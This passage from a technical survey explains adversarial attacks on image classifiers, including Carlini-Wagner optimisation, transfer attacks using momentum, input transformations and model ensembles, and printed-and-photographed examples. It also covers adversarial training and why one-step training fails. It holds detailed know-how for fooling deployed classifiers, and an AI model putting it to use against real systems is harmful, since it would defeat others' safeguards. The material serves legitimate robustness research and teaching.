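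DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. At each step it moves toward the boundary that appears nearest, and it stops once it crosses a boundary, without searching for a closer point.

### Carlini and Wagner's search

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method and put more computation into it. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

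The function f is a targeted version of the margin loss. With κ = 0, it falls to zero as soon as the target has the highest logit, and after that the attack only reduces the size of the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which gives a more confident error but requires a larger perturbation.

The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so the attacker wants the smallest c that succeeds. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always worked but made larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find c with a modified binary search. They report that in 70% of cases the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% of cases within 30%.

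Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that carry information over from previous steps, since the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. Clipping them inside the objective creates flat regions in which a pixel that has gone too far gets no gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by a change of variables:

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

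The optimiser adjusts w_i, which can be any real number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1. The pixel's value is 0.5 at w_i = 0 and about 0.98 at w_i = 2.

The max norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel, even one whose change is almost as large. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows past it, then does the reverse. For their max-norm attack, Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. Whenever the attack gets all the changes below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and run it again, and they stop when it fails. For the L0 norm, they repeatedly run the L2 attack and freeze the pixel that contributed least, until the attack can no longer find an adversarial example.

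On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack produced an average perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, whose perturbations were therefore nearly three times larger than necessary. The average rose to 0.96 for a random target class and 2.22 for the least likely class. Rounding pixels to 8 bits could undo such small perturbations, so Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Their L2 and max-norm attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

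Later work tried to find perturbations of similar size with less computation. Gowal and colleagues mention two such attacks from 2019: Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), and one by Brendel and colleagues that extends an earlier method that follows the decision boundary.

### Converting between distances and success rates

A minimum-distance attack produces one distance per image. To turn these distances into a robust accuracy, the tester chooses a budget and counts the correctly classified images whose distance exceeds it. If five correctly classified images have distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12, the robust accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.04 and 20% at 0.06. A single run therefore gives the accuracy at every budget, as long as the attack and the budget use the same norm. Gowal and colleagues quote FAB's results as robust accuracies. FAB left 44.51% accuracy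 on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the same as their tuned PGD, and 53.44% on the TRADES network, slightly less than PGD did.

Many papers report average distances, which cannot be converted into accuracy at a given budget. Suppose every image has a distance of 0.05 on one network, while on a second network half the images have a distance of 0.01 and half have 0.09. Both averages are 0.05, but at a budget of 0.03 the first network keeps 100% accuracy and the second keeps 50%. An average can also exclude the cases in which the attack failed. When Carlini and Wagner aimed FGSM at random MNIST targets, the average distance of 0.26 covered only the 42% of cases in which it succeeded.

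To estimate the smallest perturbation with a fixed-budget attack, the tester runs the attack at many values of ε and records the smallest value that works for each image. Carlini and Wagner did this for FGSM and BIM. Binary search would save time, but it assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perfect attack meets this assumption because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation, but FGSM may not, because its single step can carry the image past a misclassified region and back into the correct class.

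Measured distances and accuracies can only overstate a network's robustness, because a better attack might find a shorter distance or an error that the attack used missed.

| Attack | Objective | Label needed | Constraint | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, PGD | Lower the correct class's likelihood | True label | Fixed budget | Success or failure at ε |
| Least likely class | Raise the likelihood of the class the network ranks last | None | Fixed budget | Success or failure at ε |
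| MultiTargeted | Raise each wrong class's logit above the correct one's | True label | Fixed budget | Success or failure at ε |
| FGSM with predicted label | Lower the predicted class's likelihood | None | Fixed budget | Success or failure at ε |
| Entropy | Spread the probability evenly | None | Fixed budget | A less certain output, not always an error |
| Divergence (virtual adversarial training, TRADES) | Move the output away from the clean output | None for the perturbation | Fixed budget | A changed output, not always an error |
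| L-BFGS | Small perturbation plus loss for a chosen class | Chosen wrong class | Valid pixel values | Distance to that class |
| DeepFool | Reach the nearest linearised boundary | None | Prediction must change | Distance to any other class |
| Carlini and Wagner | Small perturbation plus targeted margin loss | Chosen wrong class | Valid pixel values | Distance to that class |

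## Perturbations that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't compute the gradients of the model they want to fool (the victim) can train or download a similar model (the source), compute the perturbation on it, and submit the altered image to the victim. This black-box attack needs no trial queries, but it works only if the perturbation transfers to the victim. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, point out that nearly all tests of such attacks let the attacker use the victim's training data, or a source trained on it. Attacks would probably do worse against a model trained on a company's private data.

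### The weaker attack transferred better

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between ImageNet networks in 2016. Two of the networks were Inception v3 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The team perturbed 1,000 images against the first model with a budget of 16, and kept the images that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the second model also got wrong.

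| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Error rate on the victim, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% |
| Least likely class, repeated steps | 100% | 13% | 32% |

The more often an attack fooled the source model, the smaller the share of its successes that also fooled other models. Part of this pattern arises because the share is calculated only over images that fooled the source model. For FGSM, these are images that a single crude step could cause the source model to misclassify, and they are probably easy to make other networks misclassify too. The least-likely-class attack succeeded on almost every image, including the hard ones.

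The last column avoids this problem by counting all 1,000 images, and FGSM and BIM are practically level there. But it also includes the images that the victim misclassifies without any attack, about 22% for Inception v3. The least-likely-class attack therefore added only about ten points of error, so it does transfer badly.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested overfitting as a possible explanation but did not test it. The idea is that repeated steps exploit details of the source model's weights that other networks don't share.

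Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found some evidence for it. They used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, which removes both counting problems. FGSM still fooled the victim more often than ten steps of BIM did in 10 of the 12 pairings of normally trained networks. BIM's success rate on the victims fell gradually as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

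The size of the perturbation could also explain that decline. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, whereas BIM can move a pixel up and then down, leaving it closer to where it started. BIM's perturbations are therefore usually smaller in the L2 norm, even with the same max-norm budget. Dong and colleagues mention that a larger L2 norm may help transfer, but they did not separate the two effects.

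### Whether models make the same mistake

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether models that misclassify the same adversarial image also give the same wrong answer. They altered MNIST digits to fool a deep maxout network, then showed them to a one-layer softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the RBF and maxout networks was 54.3%.

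Over all the maxout network's errors, including those that the other model classified correctly, the figures were 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the RBF network. Dividing these by the earlier figures gives the share of the examples that the other model also misclassified, which was about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network.

Models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the excess agreement to linearity, arguing that networks trained on the same data come to resemble the same linear classifier. The softmax result fits this explanation well, but the RBF result fits less well because that network is far from linear, and they had to suppose that its behaviour has a strong linear component. Some agreement would arise without any linearity, since almost any classifier is more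 likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

### Momentum

Most of the methods that made repeated attacks transfer keep the sign step and change the gradient that goes into it. Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running total:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

x_(t+1) = x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1))

The total g starts at zero, and the step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps. Gradients vary a lot in size from step to step, so the method divides each one by its L1 norm before adding it to the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1, which worked about best, the total is the plain sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

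Suppose one pixel's scaled derivatives over three steps are 5, −2 and 4, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down and up, so it ends one step above its original value. The running totals are 5, 3 and 7, so momentum moves the pixel up three times. (Auto-PGD's momentum acts on the image's movement instead of the gradient.)

These are the success rates when Inception v3 was the source, with a budget of 16 and ten steps for the repeated attacks:

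| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled BIM's success rate on every victim model in the table without lowering it on the source model. Dong and colleagues also measured the angle between successive perturbations and found that momentum kept the direction steadier. They argue that a steady direction moves the image past small regions where only the source model makes errors. Momentum also makes the perturbation larger, as the three-step example shows. But size can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's perturbations are at least as large and transfer less well.

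### Gradients from altered copies

Another way to avoid fitting the source model too closely is to compute the gradient on altered versions of the current image. For example, the attacker can resize the image by a random amount at each step, pad it to a fixed size, and backpropagate through both operations to the original pixels. The perturbation then enters the source model at a different scale each time, so a pattern that works at only one scale helps little.

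Averaging over shifts works on the same principle. The attacker could shift the image by a few pixels in many directions and average the gradients, but an approximation takes less computation. An image classifier responds in much the same way to a slightly shifted picture, so the gradient for a shifted copy is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging many shifted copies of a gradient amounts to blurring it. The attacker therefore computes a single gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian filter before taking the signs. Li and colleagues found that shifting the images works better than blurring the gradient.

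Look-ahead methods compute the gradient at x_t + αμg_t, a point further along the direction of the accumulated momentum, instead of at x_t. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes an attack that samples several points along the previous gradient's direction and accumulates their gradients.

Variance tuning corrects the gradient with a term computed from random points near the image:

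V(x) = (average gradient at points near x) − (gradient at x)

The attacker adds V to the current gradient before updating the momentum. If V comes from the current image, the gradient at x cancels and the method reduces to averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Li and colleagues compared variance tuning with this simple average. Variance tuning computes 20 extra gradients per step, so they gave simple averaging the same number of gradient computations, and simple averaging transferred better. Two other elaborate methods also did worse than simple baselines that used the same kinds of altered copies and the same amount of computation. Many published gains in this field may therefore come more from extra computation than from the new ideas the papers propose.

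Combining the altered copies helps a great deal. Li and colleagues used ten networks in turn as the source, with a budget of 8/255, and measured the accuracy the other networks kept. Plain BIM left them with an average accuracy of 91.58%. The best combination they found left 42.42%, using added noise, randomly dropped patches of the perturbation, resizing, shifts and a variant of momentum. Replacing the momentum variant with ordinary momentum or look-ahead changed the result by at most 0.04 percentage points.

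They also found that earlier tests had slightly overstated how well the attacks worked, because those tests skipped the resizing and cropping that deployed classifiers apply to their inputs. With ResNet-50 as the source, restoring those operations raised the victim models' accuracy under BIM from 86.16% to 87.79%.

### Choosing the source, or several

A perturbation that fools several networks at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Dong and colleagues attacked K networks together by averaging their logits,

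l(x) = w_1l_1(x) + w_2l_2(x) + … + w_Kl_K(x)

with weights that add up to one, and computing the cross-entropy loss from the result. They compared this with averaging the networks' probabilities or their losses. In one test, Inception v3 was the victim and three other networks were the sources:

| What the attacker averages | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
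| Probabilities | 42.7% | 62.7% | 83.3% |
| Losses | 42.2% | 63.1% | 81.9% |

The best single source had reached 69.8% on this victim with momentum. The table also shows plain BIM transferring far better than FGSM, the reverse of the 2016 finding, and the same happened with each of the other three networks as the victim. This is the best evidence for the overfitting explanation, because attacking three sources at once leaves less room to exploit the details of one. Perturbation size can't explain BIM's advantage, since its perturbations are no larger than FGSM's.

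Dong and colleagues won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS conference by adding momentum to their attack and averaging the logits of several models. Their method also made progress against three networks trained on adversarial examples made from other models. With Inception v3 as the only source model, the momentum attack fooled these networks 7.8% to 15.2% of the time. When the attack on each network used six source models, including the other two networks, the rate rose to between 23.3% and 40.3%.

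The design of the source model also matters. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best combination of altered copies and momentum left the victim models with an average accuracy of 58.62% when the source was Inception v3, but only 32.74% when it was a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Much of the early work used Inception networks, so it probably understated how well attacks can transfer.

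### How the methods compare now

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports reruns of more than a hundred attacks under common settings. For most of them, the source was a ResNet-50, the budget was 16/255, and the repeated untargeted attacks took ten steps. The first column below averages the results on seven undefended victims (three convolutional networks and four transformers). It leaves out the source, which Wang and colleagues include in their averages. DiffPure is a defence that tries to clean the image with a generative model before classifying it. The shift and resizing attacks also use momentum.

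| Attack | Seven undefended victims | Adversarially trained victim | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.5% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| BIM | 19.6% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Look-ahead | 37.6% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| Shifts (blurred gradient) | 31.1% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| Random resizing | 50.9% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| Variance tuning | 54.6% | 41.9% | 22.9% |
| Enhanced momentum | 58.3% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
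| MEF | 86.7% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

FGSM transfers better than plain BIM from a single source model, but both are far behind newer attacks such as MEF and OPS. MEF searches for perturbations that keep the loss high throughout a neighbourhood, and OPS combines many image transformations with random noise. Several other recent attacks did worse than variance tuning, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to papers comparing their methods with weak baselines. Their own comparison has a similar weakness, because it doesn't equalise the number of gradients each attack computes per step.

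Blurring the gradient made the momentum attack slightly less successful on undefended networks but more than twice as successful against DiffPure, so the best attack depends on the target model. The adversarially trained column is harder to interpret because an attack counts as successful there whenever the network gives a wrong answer, even on an image it would have misclassified without the attack. Adversarially trained networks misclassify more ordinary images, which may be why even weak attacks score about 40%.

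Adding source models still helps. Attacking four convolutional networks together fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for momentum with ResNet-50 alone. OPS did much better, reaching 94.8% with only one source model.

### Reaching a chosen class on another model

Making an unseen model give one particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer, and cross-entropy seems poorly suited to it. For a target class t, the gradient of the loss gives the target's logit a weight of 1 − p_t, which shrinks as the attack succeeds and falls to 0.01 once the source model gives the target a probability of 99%. In an untargeted attack, the weight on the correct class's logit is 1 − p_y, which grows as that class becomes less likely.

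The sign step is unaffected when the whole gradient shrinks uniformly, but the shrinking can still weaken a transfer attack in two ways. When the attacker averages gradients over several copies or sources, those that already favour the target contribute almost nothing, although pushing them further might have helped the attack transfer to the victim. And once the source is so confident that p_t rounds to 1, the target's logit drops out of the computed gradient. The attack then only lowers the source's remaining rival classes, which may differ from the victim's. Targeted transfer attacks often run for hundreds of steps, long enough for the source to become that confident.

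The simplest replacement is to maximise the target's logit z_t directly, so that the gradient ∇z_t has the same weight at every step. Some other replacements keep cross-entropy but divide the logits by a constant or by the gap between the two largest logits. Others change the network's internal features instead of its output.

Wang and colleagues compared targeted attacks run for 300 steps. They didn't include a plain cross-entropy attack from a single source model, so their results don't measure how much the new losses improve on it. Maximising the logit reached the chosen class on an average of 14.6% of images across the seven undefended victim models. An attack that mixes in features from unaltered images reached 47.6%. The most successful attack, L2T, reached 77.6% by learning which image transformations to combine at each step, so choosing better transformations seems to matter more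 than choosing a better loss. Against the adversarially trained network, L2T reached the chosen class on only 0.2% of images.

### Printed and photographed

A perturbation can also fail to carry over because the image changes before it reaches the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in 2016 by printing adversarial images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone, and giving the photographs to the same Inception v3 network they had attacked. A program used codes in the corners of each page to find and straighten the pictures. The team held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, deliberately did not control the angle or distance, and did not adapt the perturbations to the camera.

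They measured the damage by the destruction rate:

d = (images right before the attack, wrong after it, and right again when photographed) / (images right before the attack and wrong after it)

Each test used 102 images. In one version they chose the images at random. In the other they chose images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified with at least 80% confidence after it. These are the destruction rates at a budget of 16:

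| Attack | Random images | Images with confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class, repeated steps | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attacks rank in the same order as they do for transfer between networks. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtle patterns that repeated steps produce, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that printing and photography disturb. Selecting only images that the model confidently misclassified made FGSM's images more durable and the other attacks' images less durable. This fits the explanation if repeated attacks gain their extra confidence from the finest details.

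Further tests on digital images support it. Changes in brightness and contrast, which leave fine patterns mostly intact, destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed as many as 80% to 90% of examples from repeated attacks. The size of the perturbation probably matters as well, since photographing the images destroyed 61.1% of even the FGSM examples at a budget of 2.

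In the random sample, the network classified 36.4% of the photographed FGSM images correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 79.8% of the photographed originals. Kurakin and colleagues also showed several of their printouts to a phone app that ran a different classifier. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but mislabelled the altered ones, so some perturbations still worked after both the printing and the change of model. They did not measure how often this happens.

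## Training on these perturbations, and why one-step training fails

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs each batch of images against the network's current weights, then trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. The perturbations must be recomputed for each batch because every weight update changes which ones work. FGSM makes this practical because it adds only one gradient computation per batch. Networks trained with FGSM often resist it very well, but attacks that take several steps can still fool them on nearly every image.

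### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of: max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training of the weights θ. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. If the worst-case loss for an image is below ln 2, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error on that image.

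To train the weights, the developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to θ. The worst perturbation changes with the weights, but Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, shows that the developer can ignore that dependence when computing the gradient. The developer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient as in ordinary training.

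Suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is (θ + δ)², where the perturbation δ can be anything from −1 to 1. At θ = 2 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 9. For positive θ the worst-case loss is (θ + 1)², which has a slope of 6 at θ = 2. Holding δ at 1 and differentiating (θ + δ)² with respect to θ also gives 6. The two slopes agree because δ = 1 is still the worst perturbation when θ changes slightly.

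A poor attack breaks this agreement. At θ = 0.5 the worst perturbation is again δ = 1, and the worst-case loss has a slope of 3, so training should lower θ. An attack that returned δ = −1 would give a slope of −1, so training would raise θ and increase the worst-case loss.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Their loss has kinks, because the slope of units such as ReLUs changes abruptly, but Mądry and colleagues expect training never to land exactly on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then makes progress against that set, but not necessarily against the other allowed perturbations.

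A third problem is that they wrongly claim that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. In the example, δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie at θ = 0, with a loss of 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is 2, so training on that perturbation lowers θ, say to −0.1. The loss at δ = −1 then rises to 1.21, which is the new worst-case loss. Their proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but when perturbations tie, it doesn't follow that moving the other way lowers it. Near-ties may be common, since their 100,000 random starts found many separate maxima with almost equal loss. In their experiments, however, the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training.

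### FGSM training in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of two losses:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

For logistic regression, FGSM solves the inner problem exactly, and the loss on the perturbed images becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Adversarial training resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. But in adversarial training the penalty is inside the logarithm, so it fades once the classifier gets an image right by a wide enough margin, whereas the ordinary L1 penalty never does. On a maxout network for MNIST, an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set, while adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

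Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, overfitted without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, and with the error on perturbed validation digits used to decide when to stop, its error rate averaged 0.782% over five runs.

Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise left the error rate under FGSM at 86.2% when every pixel was moved by +ε or −ε at random, and at 90.4% when each was moved by a random amount in between. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom produce a difficult image.

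FGSM images made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than images made for the adversarially trained network did. This hinted at later trouble, because an attacker who has a network's weights should do better than one who doesn't.

Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the training gradient does not include the effect of the weights on the perturbation. By Danskin's theorem, this omission is harmless if the perturbation is the worst one allowed. FGSM may produce a perturbation far from the worst one, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that the omission is harmless.

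### Training on PGD images

Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and trained only on the perturbed images. They used one random start each time an image came up, because the image would get a new start the next time. With seven attack steps, each batch takes eight gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times wider:

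| Network | Training images | Accuracy without attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Original | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In a test with FGSM alone, FGSM training would have ranked far ahead of PGD training. Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable choice for training at smaller perturbation budgets, where it finds nearly the same images as PGD.

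"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argues that robust classification needs a larger network because the decision boundary has to go around a whole box of perturbed images, not just a single point. Very small MNIST networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 points, but accuracy under PGD attack by only 2.1.

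The much higher robustness on MNIST may be largely due to the data. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each of which set dark pixels to zero. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, so rounding undoes most changes of up to 0.3. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that rounding the pixels makes a network similarly robust without adversarial training. This doesn't work for colour photographs, because many of their pixel values are in between.

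### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues applied one-step training to an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with perturbed versions and gave these less weight in the loss. They drew a new ε for every image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

The network trained on FGSM images did better under attack than without it:

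| Training and attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM must have corrected at least half of the network's ordinary mistakes. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the same photograph gets a different perturbation if the label changes. With the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, for example, every 3 received one fixed pattern and every 7 another. A network could learn to infer the label from the pattern without using the digit itself. Training pairs every FGSM image with its correct label, so the network can learn this connection and reduce its loss by doing so.

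Training on steps towards the least likely class avoids the problem, because those steps don't use the true label. Iterative attacks don't show the problem either. Kurakin and colleagues presume that iterative perturbations are too varied for a network to recognise. Recomputing the gradient after each step probably helps too. If the first small step made the label easier to read, the loss would fall, and the next gradient would point back towards the original image.

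Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because it was rare there. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained network from 2014, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 digits, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

A network trained on FGSM images made with the predicted label kept only 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, hardly more than the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training. Training on images perturbed towards the least likely class gave 76.2%, and ordinary FGSM training, which uses the true label, gave 85.3%. The 40.9% is hard to explain, because the predicted label is usually the true one, so most of the training images should have been the same as in ordinary FGSM training.

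### Safe from one step but not from several

One-step training doesn't make a network robust, even when the perturbations are computed without the true label. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step least-likely-class images, and it had 73.9% accuracy against that attack at ε = 16. Against the repeated version of the attack, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against BIM, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%.

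Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but the networks gained no robustness and lost accuracy on ordinary images. They suspected that their networks were too small, which fits what Mądry and colleagues later found on smaller images. Because iterative attacks transferred poorly between networks, Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step training still gave some protection against an attacker who lacked the network's weights.

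### Gradients worse than random directions

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can achieve a low loss on one-step perturbations in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. Or the loss can become so sharply curved around each image that the gradient there no longer points to the damaging perturbations. In this second case, a form of gradient masking, the one-step attack produces harmless images, so the training loss is just as low even though the network is still vulnerable.

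Suppose an image has a single pixel, which an attacker can change by up to 8 levels. Darkening the pixel raises the loss slightly for the first level and then lowers it. Brightening it lowers the loss for one level and then raises it until the model misclassifies the image. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 8 levels and misses the error. An attacker who first moves 4 levels in a random direction will brighten the pixel half the time, and the gradient at that new value points toward the error.

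Tramèr and colleagues turned this into an attack that still needs only one gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(random Gaussian noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y))

The total change stays within ε. In their ImageNet tests the second step aimed at the least likely class, with ε = 16/256 and α half of that. They compared it with a single full step and with two gradient steps. These are the error rates:

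| Network | Training | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22.0% without any attack, so the plain one-step attack barely raised it. Starting with a random step worked better than starting with a step along the network's own gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that its gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. On their second adversarially trained network, two gradient steps still worked better than starting with a random step.

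The loss around the trained Inception v3 was not flat, since its gradient had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. But the gradient's direction was misleading. The one-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.02 on the trained network, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary one.

Attackers without access to the network's weights also did better than attackers with access. One-step images made on an ordinary Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3%, ten percentage points more than images made on the trained network itself. Perturbations made on the trained network were also weak against other networks. If training had merely taught the network to withstand strong perturbations, the ones made on it should still have fooled networks without that training.

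### Borrowing perturbations from other networks

The network can weaken the attack because its own weights are used to compute the perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues therefore computed some of the perturbations from other networks, which were already trained and kept fixed. For each batch, their method, ensemble adversarial training, randomly picks either the current network or one of the fixed networks to compute the perturbations.

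They tested the results with attacks made on further networks that had played no part in the training. The last column gives the error rate under the most successful of these:

| Network | Training | No attack | One-step, with the weights | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
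| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | One-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the weights. This protection depended on how well attacks transferred between networks at the time, and Dong and colleagues' momentum attack later had some success against networks trained this way. Against attackers with the weights, ensemble training gave hardly any more protection than one-step training, as repeated attacks and the random-step attack succeeded about as often on both kinds of network.

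### The random start returns

Another option is to train on the random-step attack itself. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, and the network kept over 90% accuracy against the random-step attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter had more success with a similar method, now known as FGSM-RS:

δ = clip(δ_0 + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ_0, y)))

FGSM-RS starts from a perturbation δ_0 of random noise, drawn from anywhere in the budget, and clips the result back within the budget. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), it was one of the first methods to reduce the failure of one-step training. In their tests on the same network and data, training took 1,902 seconds with FGSM-RS and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

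The same work named this failure catastrophic overfitting. A network trains normally for a while and then loses its robustness to multi-step attacks within an epoch (one pass through the training images), while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Developers won't notice the failure unless they test with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

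The random start delays the failure but doesn't rule it out. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with FGSM-RS at a budget of 16/255. The network collapsed in the thirteenth epoch and ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

### Keeping the loss linear, or adding more noise

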